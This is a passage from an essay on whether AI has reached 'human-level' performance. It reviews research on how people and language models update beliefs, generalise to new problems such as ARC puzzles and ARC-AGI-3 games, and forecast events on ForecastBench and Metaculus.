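Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, examined how 515 members of the Good Judgment Project, working alone, revised their forecasts on 481 questions. On average, they made one forecast per question and revised it once, by 20 percentage points. After joining elite teams, superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

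The researchers sorted the 515 people by how they revised their beliefs on one set of questions, then scored them on a different set. The scores below are Brier scores on the scale used earlier, where lower is better.

| Usual revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.197 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 |
| Small and frequent | 0.146 |

The size and frequency of revisions matter for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better forecasts to begin with, so they had less to correct. They also scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning but did not read more news. People who revised often started no better than anyone else and improved as events unfolded. They read more news and knew more about politics.

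Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would be bad advice. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each revision 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%, so people were under-reacting, but only slightly.

In a version of the test that uses squared changes, the typical person's forecasts moved too much. This and the earlier finding can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Enlarging every revision by 30% also enlarges the distance between the first and last forecasts by 30%, unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%, so the recalculation checks whether people ended up far enough from where they started. The test with squared changes also counts every change of direction on the way. Someone who goes from 40% to 70% and back to 50%, when the evidence justified a steady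 rise to 55%, has moved too much and still finished too low.

### Bias, noise and information

Needless movement of this kind is an example of noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates noise from two other sources of error, bias and lack of information, and illustrates the difference with the two coins. A forecaster who sees the first coin and moves from 25% to 50% or 0% is using information. One who wrongly believes that the coins land heads 60% of the time starts at 36% and is biased. One who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first also moves to 50% or 0%. That forecaster is right on average, but the movement is pure noise.

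The researchers applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts from 30 days before each question closed. The figures show how much each kind of improvement lowered the second group's Brier score, as a share of the first group's score.

| Groups compared | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people working alone and in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
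| Untrained people working alone and superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The first row is surprising because the course was meant to correct biases such as base-rate neglect, yet it hardly reduced bias. A likely explanation is that starting from a base rate gives people a stable reference point, so their forecasts have less random variation.

Some of this noise may be consistent differences between people rather than random error. The model allows each group only one overall bias. If half of a group always guessed too high and the other half always too low, the biases would cancel and the model would probably count the differences between people as noise. People can differ in this way, as the Wisconsin students did when some trusted the sample too much and others too little. Combining forecasts helps whether or not the noise is random. A follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues,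 *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

### Counting taxis

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that problems like the one about the taxi put information in a form the mind isn't used to. For most of human history, people learned how common things were by meeting them one at a time, not from percentages. He prefers to use counts, which he calls natural frequencies. Imagine 100 taxis, of which 15 are blue and 85 are green. The witness would call 12 of the blue taxis and 17 of the green ones "blue". So 12 of the 29 taxis the witness calls blue really are blue, which gives the same answer of 41% but makes it easier to see where it comes from.

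In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of this type. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the mind to a pocket calculator, which can multiply but produces nonsense if you type in binary numbers.

Most people still get these problems wrong when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. A 2017 review of many such experiments by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. Whoever writes the problem has also done part of the calculation already, by combining the base rate with the witness's reliability to get the 12 and the 17. Gigerenzer's results are good evidence that people can follow the reasoning and learn to do it themselves, but weaker evidence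 that they do it unaided, because real evidence seldom comes already sorted into counts.

Mu and colleagues mention a related complaint by the economist David Grether that stories bring in details the experimenter can't control. For example, a reader might reasonably wonder whether blue taxis work more at night. Experiments with real balls and cages avoid this problem, and people do fairly well in them.

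### Errors as a good use of limited resources

Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and colleagues argue that an efficient mind would make many of the errors people make. Thinking takes time and effort, so the best method for a real mind is the one that best balances the quality of its results against the time and effort it requires. They call this approach resource-rational analysis.

Suppose you predict what will happen by imagining it, and each outcome comes to mind in proportion to its real probability. You have to bet a dollar on one of two outcomes, and one of them has an 80% chance. If you imagine a single outcome and bet on it, you will win 68% of the time and gain 36 cents on average. If you imagine three and go with the majority, you will win 74% of the time and gain 48 cents. A perfect reasoner would win 80% of the time and gain 60 cents. But if imagining an outcome takes one second and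 placing the bet takes another, you earn 18 cents a second by imagining one outcome and 12 by imagining three. Edward Vul, Griffiths and others made a similar argument in a 2014 paper and concluded that it is often best to decide after very few samples.

Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring in a similar way. People who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust too little. If each adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before, it is sensible to stop early. In 2020 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues extended this reasoning to both classic errors. A mind that lacks the resources to work out each problem afresh will rely on shortcuts learned from earlier problems. It will neglect base rates if they were seldom useful in those problems, and likewise the evidence.

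The account fits Satopää and colleagues' finding that noise was the largest source of error in the tournament, since a mind that relies on a few samples will give different answers to the same question on different days. It fits less well with the success of the short training course, which shows that untrained forecasters were not already doing the best a human brain can. Defenders can answer that people make good use of the methods they know, but this is a weaker claim. The theory also risks explaining too much, since almost any mistake looks efficient if we assume that avoiding it takes enough effort. Such an explanation is convincing only when researchers measure the effort separately from the mistake.

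Even if every human error resulted from the best possible use of a human brain, critics could still call people narrow, though not irrational. A mind can use its resources well and still be able to do only a few kinds of task. A thermostat, for example, makes excellent use of very limited resources, but nobody considers it a general intelligence.

The argument from limits does also help defenders of human generality, by undermining the perfect reasoner as a standard. Bayes' rule is easy to apply to two bags, but a complete table of probabilities for 50 yes-or-no facts that might all depend on one another has about a million billion entries, and every further fact doubles it. No person or machine can reason perfectly about a world with so many connected facts, so failing to do so can't be what disqualifies humans. Mu and colleagues quote a 1994 suggestion by Hutchinson and Meyer that human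 suboptimality "may be a small price to pay" for flexibility. That may be right, but the bag experiments can't confirm it, because they show people's suboptimality without showing what flexibility they gain from it.

### Language models on the same tasks

Mu and colleagues also gave the bingo-cage problems to several generations of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored 12% below people in one experiment and 22% below them in a harder one, often because it ignored the starting odds. GPT-4 usually identified Bayes' rule as the right method but made mistakes in the algebra, and it performed as well as people. GPT-4o did slightly better than people, and o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, was nearly perfect.

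o1 had therefore passed the human level at this task on the floor reading of "human-level", but had moved away from it on the profile reading because it no longer made human mistakes. The comparison is also a little unfair to the students, who made quick, untrained judgements while the models wrote out a textbook calculation step by step.

Models do less well when the evidence comes in words or over many rounds. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived in stages. Their beliefs roughly followed Bayes' rule, but even when told to follow it, the models gave too little weight to weak late evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a repeated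 game, but increasingly under-reacted as the game went on. Both results resemble Edwards's conservatism, but neither shows that people would do the same in the same situation.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, a 2026 study, allows a direct comparison because it gave GPT-4o and Claude the questions from a 2019 experiment by Jack Cao and colleagues. In that experiment, people used group statistics in their own judgements but criticised someone else for doing so. The final probabilities given by people and models were both close to those that Bayes' rule produces from each participant's own starting assumptions. In another part of the study, however, at least 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, which means that the model had treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty, whatever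 the base rate. A reasoner can therefore apply the rule correctly and still be far too confident if the numbers it starts from are too extreme.

Models also misjudge how people update. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested how well they predict changes in particular people's opinions on topics such as universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. Some participants had seen a statement in favour and others a statement against, but which one they saw made no significant difference to how far their opinions then moved. The changes that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted did differ depending on the statement, so in this case the models attributed to the participants an error they had not made.

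## How well people apply what they have learned to new problems

In premise 2, the critics also claim that people generalise badly, applying little of what they learn to new cases. Generalisation covers several abilities, and people are much better at some than at others.

### Kinds of generalisation

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for applying old learning to a new task. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it near transfer when the old and new subjects are closely related, as when studying algebra makes someone better at geometry. It would be far transfer if studying algebra made someone better at Chinese.

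Extrapolation means extending a pattern beyond the range in which you have seen it. A gardener who has watched a patch of pondweed grow from one square metre to four has to extrapolate to estimate when it will cover the pond. Learning from few examples is a different ability. A child who has seen one giraffe at the zoo can usually recognise another in a picture book.

Chollet ranks generalisation by how much new situations differ from earlier ones. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, as when a program that has learned from many photographs to tell cats from dogs can sort photographs it hasn't seen. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers couldn't have foreseen. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract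 features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet considered humans, and possibly other intelligent species, the only systems capable of extreme generalisation, which is nearly the opposite of premise 2.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so what a system started with and how much practice it needed also matter. Suppose two people reach the same standard in Italian, one in six months and the other in a year. If the first grew up speaking Spanish and the second Korean, the second may well be the more efficient learner. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

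### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known evidence that people fail to use what they know comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Gick and Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

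Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The general can't send the whole army down one road, so small groups take different roads and arrive together. Pedone (2001) summarises the results of these experiments and a later series. About 10% of people found the converging-rays solution without the story, and about 30% found it after reading the story. Roughly another 50% found it when the experimenters then suggested using the story.

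Most people therefore had the knowledge they needed and could apply it, but didn't notice that it was relevant. This is a weakness, since nobody supplies hints outside the laboratory, but it is understandable. People have heard thousands of stories, nearly all of them useless for treating a tumour, and checking each one would take far too long.

The hint doesn't always help so much. In *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, which used the same puzzle, few people made the connection unprompted. After a hint, 34% of those who had understood the story solved the puzzle when the story described the spatial layout explicitly, compared with 15% when it didn't. Results for riddles are similar. *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer* reports that 15.6% of attempts at a riddle succeeded without help, compared with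 34% when people had just seen another riddle that worked the same way.

People notice the connection more often when they have seen the principle twice. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* describes a later experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which some participants read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a fire by the same method. They were more likely to solve the tumour puzzle without a hint, and two stories with different settings worked better than two with similar ones. Comparing two stories makes the shared principle easier to see, because a single story leaves it unclear which details matter.

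People may also do better in subjects they know well. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the meetings of molecular biology laboratories and heard scientists use analogies constantly. Most compared one organism or experiment with a similar one, and few came from distant fields. Working scientists seem to be good at near transfer, but the recordings offer little evidence that they often draw the kind of distant analogy that the tumour puzzle requires.

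### Chess, music and memory training

Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than the general population. Some researchers concluded that learning chess or music makes children cleverer, but clever children may simply be more likely to take up these activities and persist with them.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many experiments on training in chess, music and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). They found small to moderate benefits for children's cognitive and academic skills, but better-designed experiments tended to show smaller benefits.

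If one class learns chess while another carries on as usual, the chess players may improve because they enjoy the attention or expect to do well. A better experiment gives the second class a different new activity, which makes it an "active" control group. Published results can also mislead because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Gobet and Sala report average effects on distant skills before and after allowing for both problems, measured in standard deviations (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test).

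| Training | All experiments, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for unpublished results |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The uncorrected effects are only one to three IQ points, and the corrected ones are practically zero. The corrected figure for chess comes from just three groups of children, but the overall result is much more secure. Gobet and Sala's largest analysis covers nearly 22,000 participants, and the differences between types of training are no bigger than chance would produce. They also found near transfer, meaning that practising one memory task helps with similar ones.

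This pattern fits an old theory by Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, which *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* summarises. They proposed that learning transfers from one subject to another to the extent that the two have elements in common. Far transfer, which is transfer between subjects with little in common, should therefore be rare.

If they are right, these experiments are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they appear. Knowing how a bishop moves wouldn't help even an ideal learner with fractions, so a child who learns chess without improving at mathematics may still be able to learn mathematics. The experiments would be stronger evidence of a human limit if chess taught something useful in mathematics that learners failed to carry over. It may do so, because planning ahead and checking for mistakes help in both. The results suggest that children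 don't learn to apply these habits outside chess, at least not from a short course.

Longer training may do more. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of over 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points. Researchers disagree about whether the gain is in general ability or in the particular skills that IQ tests and schools both use.

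### Underestimating exponential growth

People extrapolate very badly when something grows by a constant factor. For example, a pollution index might stand at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 after another five years if the pattern continued. Someone who adds the latest yearly increase of 93 five more times would answer 613.

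In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and people with everyday experience of growth processes did no better.

A low guess about pollution could be sensible, because growth in the real world usually slows eventually, but money earning compound interest at a fixed rate keeps growing at that rate. If you invest $1,000 at 7% a year and leave the interest in the account, you will have about $7,600 after 30 years. If you forget that the interest earns interest, you will expect $3,100. In 2016 Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff estimated that about a third of a representative sample of Americans ignored compounding completely, even though they could earn money for accurate answers.

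How well people apply what they know depends partly on how a problem is worded. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked people how many infections could be prevented by slowing the spread of a disease. Most people gave far too low a number, but the error was smaller when the question stated how long cases took to double instead of the daily percentage increase. When people were asked how much time slower growth would gain, the typical answer was correct. People evidently have some grasp of exponential growth, but fail to use it when the wording leads them to assume that growth is linear.

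### Learning from one example

People are much better at learning new concepts. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in 2015 with handwritten characters from alphabets that participants didn't know. A participant saw one character and then had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time, but people were wrong only 4.5%. Two neural networks of the period had error rates of 8% and 13.5%.

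The researchers also wrote a program that represented characters as combinations of pen strokes, and its error rate was 3.3%. This suggests that people do well on the test because years of writing have taught them how characters are made and which differences between two examples matter, so they need only one example.

Chollet designed the puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to depend as little as possible on such acquired knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols, and they assume only what Chollet considers "core knowledge", such as small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

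People solve most of these puzzles. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), the median participant solved 70 out of 75. The mean was 58.2, because a minority did much worse. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues tested people on all 800 of the original public puzzles and found average scores of 76% on the easier half and 64% on the harder half. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person.

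AI systems now do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on the original test and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. But models may have had much more relevant practice than people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. If a solver has already seen thousands of such puzzles, a high score shows only local generalisation.

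### A video game without familiar objects

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people's skill with new problems depends on assumptions they bring with them. It used a simple game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, pick up a key and reach a door. The researchers changed what the game looked like, or in one version how the ladders worked, but kept its layout and goal the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

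| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
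| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 |

In the original game, almost everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual clues gone, players moved around almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. So many gave up before finishing that the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep people playing. The average of 20 minutes therefore probably understates how hard this version was.

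Dubey and colleagues checked whether the disguised games were simply more complicated to look at by giving smaller versions to a program that learned by trial and error and had no built-in knowledge of keys or ladders. Most of the disguises made no difference to how long the program took. It took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

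The experiment shows that people rely heavily on assumptions, but not which ones are inborn. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example. The idea that the world contains separate objects appears by the age of about two months, and grouping things by similarity at three to five months. Recognising particular kinds of object quickly, and telling a safe step from a cliff, come at about 18 months or later. Losing the assumptions that appear earliest slowed players most. We would expect this pattern if the most basic assumptions were inborn, but also if babies learned them very early and everything else built on them.

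Assumptions can also stop people from finding rewards. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much as they did.

No learner can get anything from data without some assumptions, and Chollet regards inborn assumptions as the source of people's ability to generalise. Critics could instead take these results as evidence that human generality is an illusion, because people do well only when a new problem resembles the world they know. But people kept a good deal of their efficiency without the visual clues. In a smaller game, they needed about 3,000 key presses a minute, while the learning program needed about 4 million in total. At the same rate, 20 minutes in the fully disguised game would take about 60,000 key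 presses, still far fewer than the program needed for an easier game. Some of people's remaining advantage came from knowing how gravity and the arrow keys work. When the researchers scrambled those too, they could hardly finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The most direct comparison between people and AI on new problems uses a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Most of the games are private so that developers cannot train their systems on them.

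A player's score for each level is the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the player took, with the result squared. Someone who takes 25% more actions than the baseline scores 64%, and someone who takes twice as many scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a limit on each level's score prevents one lucky shortcut from distorting the total.

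The baseline comes from nearly 500 members of the public, who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. Usually about ten people tried each game, once each. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation first used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky choice could then set the standard for everyone.

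ARC Prize included a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two people had finished it, and revised or dropped the others. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that people can solve 100% of the games, which follows from this rule. In the published results for the 25 public games, all ten players finished the easiest game, but only two out of 14 finished the hardest. Across all 25, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48%.

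When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra had scored 62.7% on one of the private sets with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level excludes people who failed it, so Astra's lead over everyone who tried was even larger.

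Memory explains most of the large gap between Astra's two scores. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI had complained that an earlier version discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the 99.9% score seems the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software.

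Even 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average person. The 48% comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones for both people and AI, so the average person would probably score lower on the games Astra played.

ARC Prize warns that a full score doesn't prove a system is AGI, although some people have made that claim for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack. Counting actions also leaves out most of Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience of a game the player needed, but not how much training or built-in knowledge the player already had. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

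### Are people poor at generalising?

Whether people look good or bad at generalising depends on what we compare them with. In the tumour experiments, people are measured against someone who makes full use of what they know. They do badly by that standard, because most of them read the answer in another form and didn't recognise it. In the experiments on exponential growth, the standard is a correct calculation, and unaided intuition falls far short. Neither comparison shows that people generalise less than another finite mind would with the same knowledge and time.

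People have usually done very well compared with other learners. They needed far less practice than the learning programs of the 2010s to recognise new characters and play new games. Astra is the first system to beat the typical person so clearly at learning games that neither had seen before. Its success shows that a system can generalise better than people do, at least in small games with fixed rules. But if learning such a game is evidence that Astra generalises, it is also evidence that the people who learned it do.

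People also rarely did equally well. Some finished games that most others abandoned, and a minority failed puzzles that the median person found easy. As a group, people could solve every game, but most attempts failed. Anyone who uses these games to define human-level generalisation has to decide whether one person must be able to solve them all.

Premise 2 is therefore right that people often fail to apply what they know to a distant subject, but wrong if it means that they can learn to solve only problems close to those they have practised. The players who finished an unfamiliar game typically needed about eight minutes. MIRI's hypothetical "Kludge AI", a collection of narrow programs joined together, could not have learned the game unless one of its programs already fit it.

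## Which people set the human level in forecasting

Forecasting should be one of the easier areas in which to define "human-level", because it is one kind of task and the Brier score, where lower is better, puts people and machines on the same scale. But whether an AI's score reaches the human level depends on whose score we compare it with. That could be an average member of the public, the combined forecast of a crowd, a professional, or a team of professionals. We could also compare it with the price on a betting market, or even with chance.

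When AI reaches human-level forecasting depends on which people set the level. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the community of people who forecast on its website by April 2026, and its selected professionals, the Pro Forecasters, by mid-2027.

### The human scores from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. It uses two types of question. Software generates the "dataset questions" from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and many concern one-off events.

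*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters on 200 questions. Each member of the public spent an hour on 20 questions. Each superforecaster also received 20 questions but had nine days, and from about halfway through could read and discuss the other superforecasters' forecasts. The researchers scored each group's median forecast.

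| Forecaster (2024) | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the best model did far better than chance. Overall, it did about as well as the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters. But it did better than the public on dataset questions and worse on market questions, so a different mix of the two would have changed its overall standing against the public.

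The public's 0.121 is the score of the median forecast from about 49 people on each question, and a median usually beats most of the people behind it. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores average 0.117, but the median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Claude was therefore probably already forecasting better than the typical member of the public. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the same objection to its comparison of a single model with the superforecasters' median, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd.

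The gap between the public and the superforecasters reflects time pressure as well as skill. The public had an hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each, which left little time to look anything up.

### Parity with superforecasters in July 2026

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The top system, from the British startup Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions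 more often call for judgement about something new, while dataset questions favour a machine that can look up a lot of data.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results could come from equally accurate forecasters, or from forecasters whose accuracy differs by too little for the test to detect.

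The comparison also spans two years, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since. If the newer questions were easier, the AI systems would get better scores even if they were no better at forecasting. To correct for this, the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. For dataset questions, which have no market price, it uses a statistical model to jointly estimate how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is.

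Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the results for market questions. On the 57 questions from 2024 that now have an answer, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. This gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017, compared with −0.022 for Cassi's system. Cassi's system has beaten the market prices of its time by slightly more than the superforecasters beat those of theirs, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

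The adjustment works only if a given lead over the market is equally hard to earn on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters gain most on questions where the market is least certain, but correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' result. The markets themselves may also have improved, which is harder to check. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes AI companies that bet on prediction markets. If their trading has made prices more accurate, the market is harder to beat in 2026 than it was in 2024, and the comparison understates the machines' skill.

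The institute's published scale, the Brier Index, can also mislead. It gives 50 points to someone who always answers 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. On market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because the index combines their lead over the market with the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and that average had risen. The drop therefore doesn't show that people had become worse at forecasting.

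The market price is a harder standard to meet than the public's median forecast. Dominus compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The evidence that even elite human forecasters meet this standard is therefore weak.

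### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the two-year gap by giving its Pro Forecasters and AI systems (bots) the same questions at the same time. To score each yes/no question, it divides the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts the average score into probabilities.

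| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? | Bots' probability for the actual outcome when professionals give 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest contest. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than 90% of the time.

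In the contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals answered 99 questions, with three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions both groups answered.

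Whether bots match professionals in the same contest depends on whether teams or individuals are compared. In summer 2026 the two teams were practically level. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six. In spring, nine of the ten had beaten every bot. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than team results, but the pattern is plausible, since some professionals are better than others.

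The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten had done in 2024. The scoring method matters too. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, so they would have won on a count of questions, but the average score was nearly even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

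### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and each season lasts about four months. In spring 2026 the best AI came third. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people took third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

This result is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than the narrow contests between teams, though it sounds more decisive, because some of the best may not have entered. Luck also affects the results, since a season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Preseen, the company whose AI came third in spring, missed the top five the following season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares Cup results to exhibition matches. De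 Neufville works with Preseen and so has no obvious reason to play down what AI has achieved.

The Cup also shows how much a ranking depends on whom it includes. Metaculus's review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, reports that one of the website's simpler bots came 33rd in the spring Cup. That put it in the top 3% when compared with all 1,130 people who took part. But only 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd against that group, behind most of them.

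### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objections deserve an answer. They apply much more to some of these contests than to others.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with people's forecasts from 2024. This is true, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and machines forecast at the same time. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores up to date and noted that the professionals had led "by a large margin". That was accurate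 for 2024 and 2025, but the margin has since almost disappeared.

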